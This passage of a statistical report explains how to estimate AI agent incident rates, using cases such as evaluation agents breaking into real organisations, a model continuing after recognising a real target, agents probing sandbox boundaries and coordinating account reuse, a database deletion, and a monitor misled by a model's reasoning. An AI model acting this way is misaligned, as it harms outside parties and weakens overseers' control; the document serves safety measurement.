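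| Tool calls | Actions that can do damage directly | An agent that works in smaller steps appears safer |
| Agent-hours | Agents that work for long periods | A faster model does more in an hour |
| Deployed agents | Checking accounts and permissions | An idle agent counts as much as a busy one |
| Users | The chance that a given customer is affected | One user may run an agent once a week and another 50 at a time |

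The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose two agents each cause 12 incidents in a year (these numbers are invented). Agent A does 100,000 tasks of five minutes, and agent B does 20,000 tasks of two hours. Per 1,000 tasks, A causes 0.12 incidents and B causes 0.6, so A looks five times safer. But A works for about 8,300 hours and B for 40,000. Per 1,000 hours, A causes 1.4 incidents and B causes 0.3, so B looks nearly five times safer. A company choosing between them for the same job should compare them on that job, since neither rate shows which is safer at it.

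Ideally, a company would measure exposure by counting the opportunities for each kind of incident. For a deletion like the one at Replit, it would count sessions in which an agent held credentials for a live database. For prompt injection, it would count the emails and web pages from strangers that an agent read. Few companies could keep a separate count for every kind of incident, but many could record runs and hours and split them by the access the agent had.

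Whatever the measure, the incidents and the exposure must come from the same agents, the same period and the same search. A company can easily break this rule by adding an incident to its list without updating the exposure figure.

### How uncertain a small count is

Even with the right exposure, a rate based on a handful of incidents is uncertain because chance affects how many occur. The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that incidents occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the expected number of incidents is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k is:

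**P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!**

The expected number of incidents, μ, is the incident rate multiplied by exposure, which is 4 a month for the company in the introductory example. That company would have no incidents in e^(−4), or about 2%, of months, and between one and eight in about 96% of months. A manager who saw one incident in March and seven in April might think something had broken, even though the agents were as safe as before.

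In practice, statisticians know the count but not the rate, so they look for the lowest and highest values of μ that are reasonably compatible with the count. For a 95% confidence interval, the lower limit is the μ at which a count this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance. The upper limit is the μ at which a count this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time if the model's assumptions hold.

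| Incidents observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | about 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 | 6 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

Dividing both limits by exposure gives the interval for the rate. A count of three incidents is therefore compatible with rates that differ by a factor of 14.

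A count of zero still puts an upper bound on the incident rate. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the rate after n trials without an incident is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

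If the example company completed 15,000 tasks without an incident, it could say with 95% confidence that the rate was at most one in 5,000. At 20,000 tasks a month, that would take about three weeks. To show with the same confidence that the rate was at most one in a million, it would need 3 million tasks without an incident, which would take twelve and a half years.

The rule also shows why a report of no incidents is hard to interpret without the number of runs. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The upper bound would be 1% if the scan covered 300 runs, but one in 100,000 if it covered 300,000.

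### Anthropic's scans of its own transcripts

Anthropic has published more about exposure than most developers. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began reviewing its past cybersecurity evaluations. It examined 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents involving six runs. In each incident, a model broke into the systems of a different real organisation while trying to complete a practice exercise. Four of the six runs involved attacks on the same company. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything, so a count based on their complaints would have been zero.

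Anthropic's first scan, which used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs in August while assembling material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* notes that the company notified those affected but gave few other details.

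Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic, the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic already knew of all four before the search, although *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) implies in its headline that the company needed the search to find them.

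The table gives the rates that these figures imply, with Poisson intervals.

| Count | Exposure | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 evaluation runs | 43 | 16 to 93 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 evaluation runs | 21 | 4 to 62 |
| 7 runs | 481 million transcripts | 0.015 | 0.006 to 0.030 |

Six in 141,006 is about 4.3 per 100,000 runs. The rate from the wider search is almost 3,000 times lower, although it includes one more run with an incident. The rate fell largely because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of transcripts, and in most of them an incident of this kind was probably close to impossible, because the agent had no internet access or nobody had asked it to attack anything. The drop therefore does not mean that the models became 3,000 times safer between July and September. The wider search also counted transcripts instead of runs, and one run could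 account for several transcripts because the search included logs from subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work).

The figure of 141,006 is much better than the other exposure figure for judging how the models behave when they can reach the internet, but it may still be too large. All four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner, in environments that had internet access by mistake. The number of runs in those misconfigured environments would be more informative. If there were 2,000 such runs, for instance, the first scan's six runs would give a rate of 3 in 1,000.

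The risk of an incident may also depend on how long a run lasts. The seven runs with incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. If most of the other runs were much shorter, the rate per run understates the risk in long ones, and a developer that moved to longer runs should expect more incidents even with the same model.

Dividing seven runs by 141,006 would also be wrong. The seventh run came from the set that the first scan had missed, so the denominator should include all the runs in that set. The correct rate could be higher or lower than 4.3 per 100,000, depending on how many runs Anthropic had overlooked.

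A search that misses incidents produces a rate that is too low. If it finds a share s of them, the true rate is roughly the observed rate divided by s, and the upper bound after a search that finds none becomes 3/(n × s) instead of 3/n. The wider search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which is encouraging, but a search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). The four incidents were also an easy test, because Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search.

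Some evidence suggests that a model can misjudge such transcripts. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which looks for sabotage and recklessness after the event, on the transcript of the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it judged the activity to be allowed based on the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as a simulation. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A different tool searched the 481 million transcripts and did find the PyPI case. Still, a model-based search could miss an unknown incident with equally persuasive reasoning.

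### The UK tests of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a far smaller sample and a far higher rate. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, in order to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes conditions that made trouble more likely:

- The agents had open internet access, which AISI had granted so that they could download tools.
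- AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.
- In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone.
- No monitor was watching the runs for out-of-scope actions as they happened.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 and found 10 with unsanctioned actions.

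Ten in 122 is 8.2%. Because this is a share of a fixed number of runs and not especially rare, the Wilson interval for a proportion is more suitable than the Poisson interval. For an observed share p in n runs it is:

**[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)**

The 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) runs from 4.5% to 14.4%. The rate differs greatly between models. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies the following split.

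| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and it had behaved the same way, the share would have been about 21%. The other five models had no incidents in their 44 combined runs, but even a true rate of several percent could have produced that result.

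### Runs that share a cause

All these intervals assume that runs are independent, meaning that an incident in one run doesn't change the probability of an incident in another. Agent runs often violate this assumption, because copies of one model have the same weaknesses and a misconfigured environment exposes every agent in it.

At AISI, the agents also influenced one another. One left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours that came mainly from one sustained line of activity, so the 10 runs are weaker evidence than 10 separate failures would be.

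A standard correction is the design effect. If runs come in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then the effective number of runs is:

**effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Suppose AISI's runs fell into groups of 10 with ρ = 0.3 (both numbers are invented). The divisor would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 122 runs would give about as much information as 33 independent runs. The estimate would still be 8.2%, but the interval would widen to between about 3% and 22%. Anyone with the full logs could estimate ρ from them.

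Anthropic's cases are closely connected. Four of the seven runs were of the same exercise, whose fictional target shared a name with a real company, so these are better treated as one group. All four incidents involved the same partner and the same kind of misconfiguration, so Stan treats them as a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four independent model failures. That is right about how the agents got out, but the models' behaviour still matters, because the internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 carried on.

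For estimating how often evaluation environments are misconfigured in this way, the count is arguably one. The Poisson interval for a count of one runs from 0.03 to 5.6, so the record is almost no help in predicting how soon it will happen again.

The rule of three is least reliable when incidents share a cause. A company might run a million tasks in a properly isolated environment without an incident and conclude that its rate is below three per million. If an engineer then accidentally opens the network, every agent runs under conditions that were absent from all of those tasks. The earlier record would still be good evidence about isolated agents, but it would no longer apply to the agents the company is running.

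### Why neither figure is a failure rate for products

Neither the 8.2% nor the 4.3 per 100,000 is the chance that a commercial agent will attack outsiders. In both sets of tests, the developer or evaluator had asked the agent to break into a system and had left off safeguards that come with the released product. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, and that the configurations it tested are not on sale.

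Anthropic later checked how its normal safeguards would have handled the three incidents disclosed in July. The classifiers that accompany Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The automatic permission checks in Claude Code, its coding product, would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 case and 55% in the Opus 4.7 case, but only 7% in the internal research model case. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on incidents it already knew about, but they support the claim that the rate of this kind of incident would be lower in ordinary use.

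The test rates aren't upper bounds for products either, because customers' agents work with real credentials, read hostile emails and handle live databases, none of which featured much in these exercises. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database outside any hacking challenge. Anthropic also found recklessness outside cybersecurity. In simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and operations, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its sandbox (its isolated environment) in about 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 almost never did. These scenarios were built to provoke the behaviour, so their rates also describe a model under particular conditions.

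To get from a test to ordinary use, one has to know how often the test's conditions arise:

**rate in use = sum over all conditions of (share of tasks under a condition × incident rate under it)**

If one customer task in 100,000 resembled AISI's challenge, and 8.2% of those led to an incident, that condition would contribute 0.8 incidents per million tasks. The one in 100,000 is invented, and a realistic figure would have to come from records of what customers' agents do. The formula also shows how a test rate can be useful without being a forecast, because a developer can reduce the rate under a dangerous condition or make the condition rarer. AISI is now making the condition rarer by restricting internet access.

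### Self-driving cars, where exposure is public

Cars are a useful comparison because some companies publish how far their vehicles have driven. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports give only the number of crashes, which the agency warns it has not adjusted for exposure.

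Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several American cities, publishes the missing figure, its mileage. By September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles without a human driver. Researchers can use the mileage to compare Waymo's crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for or with Waymo, did this in 2025 for the first 56.7 million miles and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Because the mileage and crash reports are public, people outside the company can check the calculations and debate which human drivers to use for comparison.

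Deaths are much harder to assess because they are so rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to travel 3 / (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had had no deaths in their 127 million miles, the upper bound would have been 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate.

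Estimating the rate itself takes far longer. A margin of 20% either way requires about (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, events. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. Estimating an incident rate for agents with the same precision also requires roughly 96 independent incidents. Anthropic has four, and they are not independent.

Agents accumulate exposure far more quickly than cars. Hundreds of millions of transcripts would be enough for most purposes if each were a comparable, independent trial and the developer could be sure it had noticed every incident. But agent incidents are easier to miss than fatal crashes. Anthropic's agents, for example, entered companies that never noticed. Tasks also vary more than miles, although a mile on a motorway differs from a mile past a school.

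Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the cars' performance stays the same over all those miles, but companies keep changing the software. AI developers also replace their models within months, so a clean record for last year's model is only indirect evidence about this year's. Waymo can at least compare successive versions on the same streets, but an agent's tasks often change along with the model, because people give a more capable agent harder work.

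### Who holds the figures for agents

Developers hold most of the exposure data. They can count runs, hours, tool calls and, for customers who use their services directly, accounts. They have also shown that they can share such figures in confidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR obtained non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, including how the companies use their models internally. In November 2026, METR published another report after investigating at Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that report concerns the pace of AI research and is separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents. It therefore doesn't settle the questions about the scans.

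Some figures are public, but they are scattered and mostly concern the developers' own activity. Besides Anthropic's two totals and AISI's 122 runs, OpenAI has said that it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. It has also said that a monitor of its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in about five months. Around 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, raised an alert of moderate severity, and none raised an alert of the highest severity. If "tens of millions" is cautiously read as 10 million, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 per million runs for the most severe category. That bound holds only if the monitor misses nothing and the runs are independent, and it applies only to OpenAI's staff using coding agents under OpenAI's supervision.

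The larger gap is in data on commercial use. A developer may know that a business sent a million requests to its model without knowing whether the agent could delete the customer database. The business knows what the agent could do, but has data only on its own use, which is usually too little to estimate the rate of a rare incident. Combining their data would require an intermediary that both trust, such as an insurer, an industry body or one of the US centres that already receive voluntary incident reports.

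Companies have an understandable reason to withhold exact usage figures, which reveal how well a product is selling. They could publish rounded numbers, or give exact ones to an auditor who publishes only the rates. A minimal quarterly table would need the number of runs and agent-hours for each model, split by whether the agent had internet access, whether it could change live systems and whether the normal safeguards were on. It should also include the share of runs that were searched for incidents and how they were searched.

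An incident report could include part of this information before companies agree on anything so ambitious. The operator could state how many runs used the same model, task and environment in the same period, since four attacks in five runs would call for a very different response from four in 50,000. Investigators have to look for those runs anyway, to see whether the failure occurred elsewhere.

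## Comparing incident records over time and between sources

Few developers publish exposure figures, so anyone judging whether agents are becoming safer usually has to rely on changes in public incident counts. Most of these counts are rising. But the records differ so much in what they include and how their editors find incidents that a rise in one is weak evidence about agent safety until someone rules out other explanations.

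### Five records side by side

The Orca AI Incident Archive, the newest of the main records, opened on 24 September 2026. Mynavi News (2026) describes it as an open database from the makers of OrcaRouter, a commercial gateway that passes customers' requests to AI models. The Agent Incident Registry also comes from a vendor, since Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products. Both vendors may benefit if agents look dangerous. That doesn't make their records wrong, but it is a reason to check what they count.

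| Record | Run by | What it includes | How it gathers events | Size | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Alleged harm or near harm from any AI system | Anyone can submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors review them | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 | About 260 more than in October 2025 |
| OECD monitor | An intergovernmental body | Incidents and hazards from any AI system | Software groups news articles, and a language model classifies them | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026 | Rising monthly counts |
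| MIT tracker | A university research group | The AI Incident Database's incidents | A language model adds labels | As above | Rising shares for fraud, false information and intentional harm |
| Agent Incident Registry | A vendor's staff | Agent failures, attacks, vulnerabilities and demonstrations | Staff search 17 kinds of source, and a curator checks each record | 487 records up to 5 September 2026 | None claimed |
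| Orca AI Incident Archive | A vendor | Agent security events, vulnerabilities, research and policy news | The vendor collects reported cases and adds to past months as it finds more | 354 records up to 22 September 2026 | 121 in 2025, 232 in the first nine months of 2026 |

The OECD monitor contains more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, although the two probably rely on much the same news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, attribute part of the gap to the OECD's software, which groups articles over a rolling four-day window. An article that appears a week later may therefore be counted as a new incident, and coverage of a serious event can continue for months or years. The software also picks up articles that aren't about an event. For example, OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in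 API Security Incidents* (2026) summarises a report on how many organisations had suffered breaches, whereas OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), from the same month, describes a real event that caused a 30-hour outage.

The AI Incident Database has human editors but depends on a small group of contributors. By spring 2026, 123 named people had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that only a very small fraction of the AI incidents in the media reach the database, almost all of them through English-language articles. If a few busy contributors became interested in agents, the number of recorded agent incidents would go up.

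The MIT tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's incidents, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. Most of the trends MIT reports are in shares of the total, not counts. The share of incidents that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, but the number of such incidents could still have risen. If they rose from 40 out of 100 incidents to 60 out of 200, their share would fall from 40% to 30%. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents, so the overall trends are weak evidence about agents.

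Only 138 of Orca's 354 records are accidents. The rest are 85 pieces of research, 70 policy developments, 46 vulnerabilities and 15 threat reports. Of all 354 records, only 127 involve confirmed harm. The busiest month was September 2026, with 51 records in 22 days, although late reporting would normally make the latest month look too quiet. September may have been unusually eventful, or the vendor may have searched recent news more thoroughly just before the launch.

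Mengesha and colleagues provide a good test of how far the sources can diverge. They searched two of the databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and separately estimated the total number of such conversations in the United States from usage data. The subject isn't agent security, but the same question and the same two years produced these results:

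| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| OECD cases after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database, lowest estimate | 2 | 10,014 | about 5,000 times |
| Estimate from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The jump in the AI Incident Database comes almost entirely from two entries that each covered many conversations or chatbot characters. These growth figures are all arithmetically correct, but quoting the 5,000 as a trend would be badly wrong.

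### What the Agent Incident Registry's figures mean

Kumar and colleagues are unusually careful about the limits of their figures. Of the registry's 487 records, 441 involve generative AI, and most of the rest involve machines such as self-driving cars. The paper's main analysis uses the 336 generative AI records in which the system itself acted, of which 81 (24%) involved realised harm. In most of the other generative AI records, the system was the target of an attack or produced output that a person acted on.

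This doesn't mean that a quarter of agent failures do harm. The cells that Kumar and colleagues publish add up as follows:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the field | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 336 | 81 |

Nearly all events from the field caused harm, but hardly any disclosures or demonstrations did. The 24% share of entries involving harm therefore mostly reflects how many of each kind entered the registry. If security researchers had published half as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same small proportion causing harm, the share would have been about 37% with no change in how agents behaved.

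The share of records with realised harm, 24%, also depends on a few prolific publishers. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, and removing it raises the share to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources leaves 67 harmful events in 166 records, or 40%. Kumar and colleagues present these as checks on the sample, not as better estimates. An ordinary 95% interval for the original share runs from 20% to 29%. When they instead resampled whole websites, to allow for the similarity of records from one source, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%, though it still describes only the records collected.

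Changing which records are included has a similar effect. The share is 22% among the records with the strongest evidence, 33% when the sample includes every system that acted, generative or not, and 38% for the whole registry.

The most tempting figures concern autonomy. Realised harm appears in 8% of records about assistants, which respond to a user's requests, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, which run without a person approving each step. It would be natural to conclude that autonomy makes agents more harmful, but the proportion of events from the field rises in almost the same way:

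| Autonomy | Records | From the field | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Asks for approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

Most records about assistants are research findings, while most records about fully autonomous agents are real attacks and failures. Among real attacks and failures alone, harm occurred in 6 of 7 cases involving assistants, 40 of 52 involving semi-autonomous agents and 30 of 33 involving fully autonomous agents, so the steep rise disappears. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every autonomy level had the same mix of disclosure types, and obtained 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the order of the table. The figure for agents that ask for approval is particularly uncertain because it depends heavily on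 three records.

There are still good reasons to expect autonomy to increase the risk, since nobody is there to stop a bad command. But finding out would require knowing how many autonomous agents ran without an incident, which the registry doesn't record. For the same reason, Kumar and colleagues don't treat changes in its annual counts as a trend in risk.

### Five reasons why a count can rise

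A published count depends on at least five things:

**published incidents = exposure × incident rate × share detected × share that fits the definition × share disclosed**

These factors multiply, so several small changes can produce a large one. Orca recorded about 2.6 times as many events per day in 2026 as in 2025. If the use of agents had grown by half, and detection, the scope of the definition and disclosure had each grown by a fifth, the count would have risen by a factor of 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 2.6, with no change in the incident rate. These growth figures are invented, but they are not unreasonably large.

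Growth in use can hide an improvement in safety. In the chatbot example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which people sought support about self-harm tripled from 4 million to 12 million, while bad responses rose by a factor of only 1.7. The rate of bad responses per conversation therefore fell by over 40%. But when they allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, they put the probability that use had grown while the rate fell at 59%, and in 32% of simulations the data supported no classification.

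The best public evidence that agents themselves may be getting worse comes from *Scheming in the wild*, by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026). They collected posts on X that included screenshots of AI conversations or links to them, and used a language model to find incidents in which a system seemed to have acted covertly or against its user's intentions. The number they found rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the month starting 12 October 2025 to 319 in the month ending 12 March 2026. Over the same period, posts that seemed to describe such behaviour rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so greater attention is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

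A higher rate of incidents per use is only one of the remaining explanations. People may also have used agents more, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no figures for, or begun to post better evidence, such as full logs from coding agents. Of the 698 incidents over the whole period, 516 scored 5 out of 9, the minimum for inclusion, so a small change in how clearly people documented their complaints could have moved many posts across that threshold.

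Better detection raises incident counts for past months as well as the present. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that a dataset from Transluce, a research organisation, moved the earliest known agent activity of this kind from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025. OpenAI says its review of old logs will take months and that it has been notifying "dozens of third parties". A chart of 2026 incidents made in 2027 may therefore look quite different from one made today.

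Changing a definition, even for good reasons, can make earlier and later incident counts incomparable. If a database adopts the US agencies' definition of a control incident, its count may rise because harm is no longer required, or fall because prompt injections no longer qualify. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if editors leave technology-based categories unchanged, most new incidents end up under "other", but if they keep revising the categories, the years are no longer comparable.

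Changes in reporting can raise or lower incident counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an incident index for insurers, notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports, which makes incidents appear to grow along with use. But journalists may stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine, and the paper treats this underreporting as probably the stronger effect. Uneven reporting also affects comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, but warns that databases over-represent large English-speaking companies.

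*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares news-based records of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with California's mandatory collision reports. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded no more than four incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation was only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting didn't produce a statistically significant correlation. A method for finding abrupt changes identified five in the state's figures and three in the database's, but only two coincided. The comparison is a little unfair because the database also included some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas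 under human supervision. Still, a news-based count of agent incidents is unlikely to do better, since a collision on a public street is easier to notice than an unauthorised login.

A biased record can still show a trend if the bias is constant, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. A database that records 5% of incidents every year will show the correct percentage change. When nobody knows whether the share has changed, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen as the possible share of unreported incidents grows. For example, suppose published incidents double from 40 to 80, and the share of incidents made public in each year could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. The true number could have halved from 400 to 200 or risen eightfold from 100 to 800.

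### Correcting for reporting delay

Incident counts for recent months are too low because many incidents aren't public yet. Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease reports. They correct for it by estimating what share of recent cases has been reported, a method called nowcasting.

The simplest version assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which the same fraction of the remaining undisclosed incidents becomes public each day. If the median delay is m days, the probability that an incident is public after a days is 1 − 2^(−a/m). Averaging this over incidents spread evenly across the last w days gives:

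**share already public = 1 − (1 − 2^(−w/m)) / ((w/m) × ln 2)**

With the Agent Incident Ledger's median of 70 days and a window of 30 days, the share is 1 − 0.257/0.297, or about 13.5%. Five known incidents from the last 30 days would imply about 37 in total (5/0.135). The table shows what an observer would see if 37 incidents happened in every 30-day period and all of them eventually became public.

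| Period | Share already public | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 91 to 120 days ago | 65% | 24 |
| 61 to 90 days ago | 52% | 19 |
| 31 to 60 days ago | 36% | 13 |
| Last 30 days | 13.5% | 5 |

The number of known incidents falls by almost 80% over four months, even though nothing changed in that time. A company that introduced a new safeguard at the start of this period could easily make the mistake of crediting the safeguard with the fall.

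The correction multiplies the random error in the count as well as the count itself. A count of five has a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 11.7, so the corrected interval is 12 to 86. The corrected figure is precise enough to show that an apparent improvement may be false, but not to distinguish 30 incidents from 50.

The 70-day median is biased downwards because slow disclosures are missing from the Ledger. If incidents had occurred at a steady rate for one year and delays were exponentially distributed, a median of 70 days among the disclosed cases would correspond to a true median of about 136 days. The share already public after 30 days would be 7%, and five known incidents would imply a total of about 69 instead of 37.

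Statisticians can reduce this bias by comparing each delay with the longest one the record could have contained for that incident. An incident that occurred 40 days before the cut-off and took 35 days to appear is then evidence only about delays of up to 40 days. This method requires the date of each incident, which databases don't always have. The AI Incident Database's *ai agent system developers* page dates two incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations to 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed them. The agents had acted earlier, so these entries appear to have had no delay.

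The exponential assumption is also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution, which allows for a few extremely long delays, fitted the delays in the AI Incident Database better. For autonomous vehicles, their fitted median was about 17 days but the mean was 170 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day. Delays for agent incidents probably vary just as much. A user may post about a deleted database the same afternoon, whereas a developer may find a break-in only when it searches old logs. A tracker should therefore estimate the delay separately for each kind of incident, although the Ledger has only 59 incidents, so there won't be many of each kind. McGregor, who worked on the study, told the NIST workshop that nowcasting was possible but "super hard".

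### Estimating the incidents that no record contains

Correcting for delay adds incidents that will become public later, but not those that never will. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report. One method for estimating an unseen total is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

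With incidents, two databases take the place of the two catches. If one lists n₁ incidents, the other lists n₂ and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 30 are in both (these numbers are invented). The first database contains 30 of the second's 50 incidents, or 60%, so it presumably contains about 60% of all incidents, and the total would be about 60/0.6 = 100. The two databases list 80 different incidents between them, so about 20 are missing from both.

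This estimate works only if being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. The databases must also use the same definition and cover the same period, and someone has to match their entries correctly. If the matcher missed 6 of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 100 to 125.

News-based databases violate the independence condition. Suppose 400 incidents occurred and newspapers covered 100 of them. Two databases that each took a random selection from the newspapers could easily have the numbers in the example, and the formula would again give 100. That is the number of incidents the press covered, and the other 300 would have no effect on the estimate. Shared sources increase the overlap between databases, which lowers the estimated total and makes the records look more complete than they are. In the extreme case of the AI Incident Database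 and the MIT tracker, which contain the same incidents, the formula would imply that none were missing.

It would be the same mistake to conclude that Kumar and colleagues had found most incidents because 115 of the registry's 602 candidates were duplicates. They reject this inference because their sources overlapped and weren't a random sample.

The method would work better with lists compiled for different reasons, such as a developer's search of its own transcripts and the security logs of the organisations its agents contacted. Even these aren't fully independent, because a dramatic break-in is more likely to appear in both. This again makes the estimate too low, so the result is best treated as a minimum.

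### Repeating the same test

Another approach is to put each new model through the same test instead of relying on reported incidents. The tester sets the number of runs, logs everything and applies one definition of an incident, so growth in use, better detection and greater disclosure can't affect the result.

AISI published a comparison of this kind in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. All the runs were simulated, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers for the tests of Astra.

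This is much better evidence of a difference between two models than any of the databases could provide. Its strength depends on the number of runs. If each model had 48, which would fit both percentages, the 95% intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the figures count completed attacks, so a more capable model could score higher by succeeding more often, even if both models attempted attacks equally often. A test series should therefore report attempts and successes separately.

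Tracking a trend requires results from several generations of models, not just two models, and the test conditions have to stay the same. In AISI's tests of July 2026, Sol took unsanctioned actions in 2.9% of its runs. Comparing this figure with Sol's September results would not show that Sol had become worse, because the task, the network and the definition of a bad outcome were all different. When a test becomes too easy or its contents leak, the tester should run some older models on both the old and the new version, so that readers can compare results across the two.

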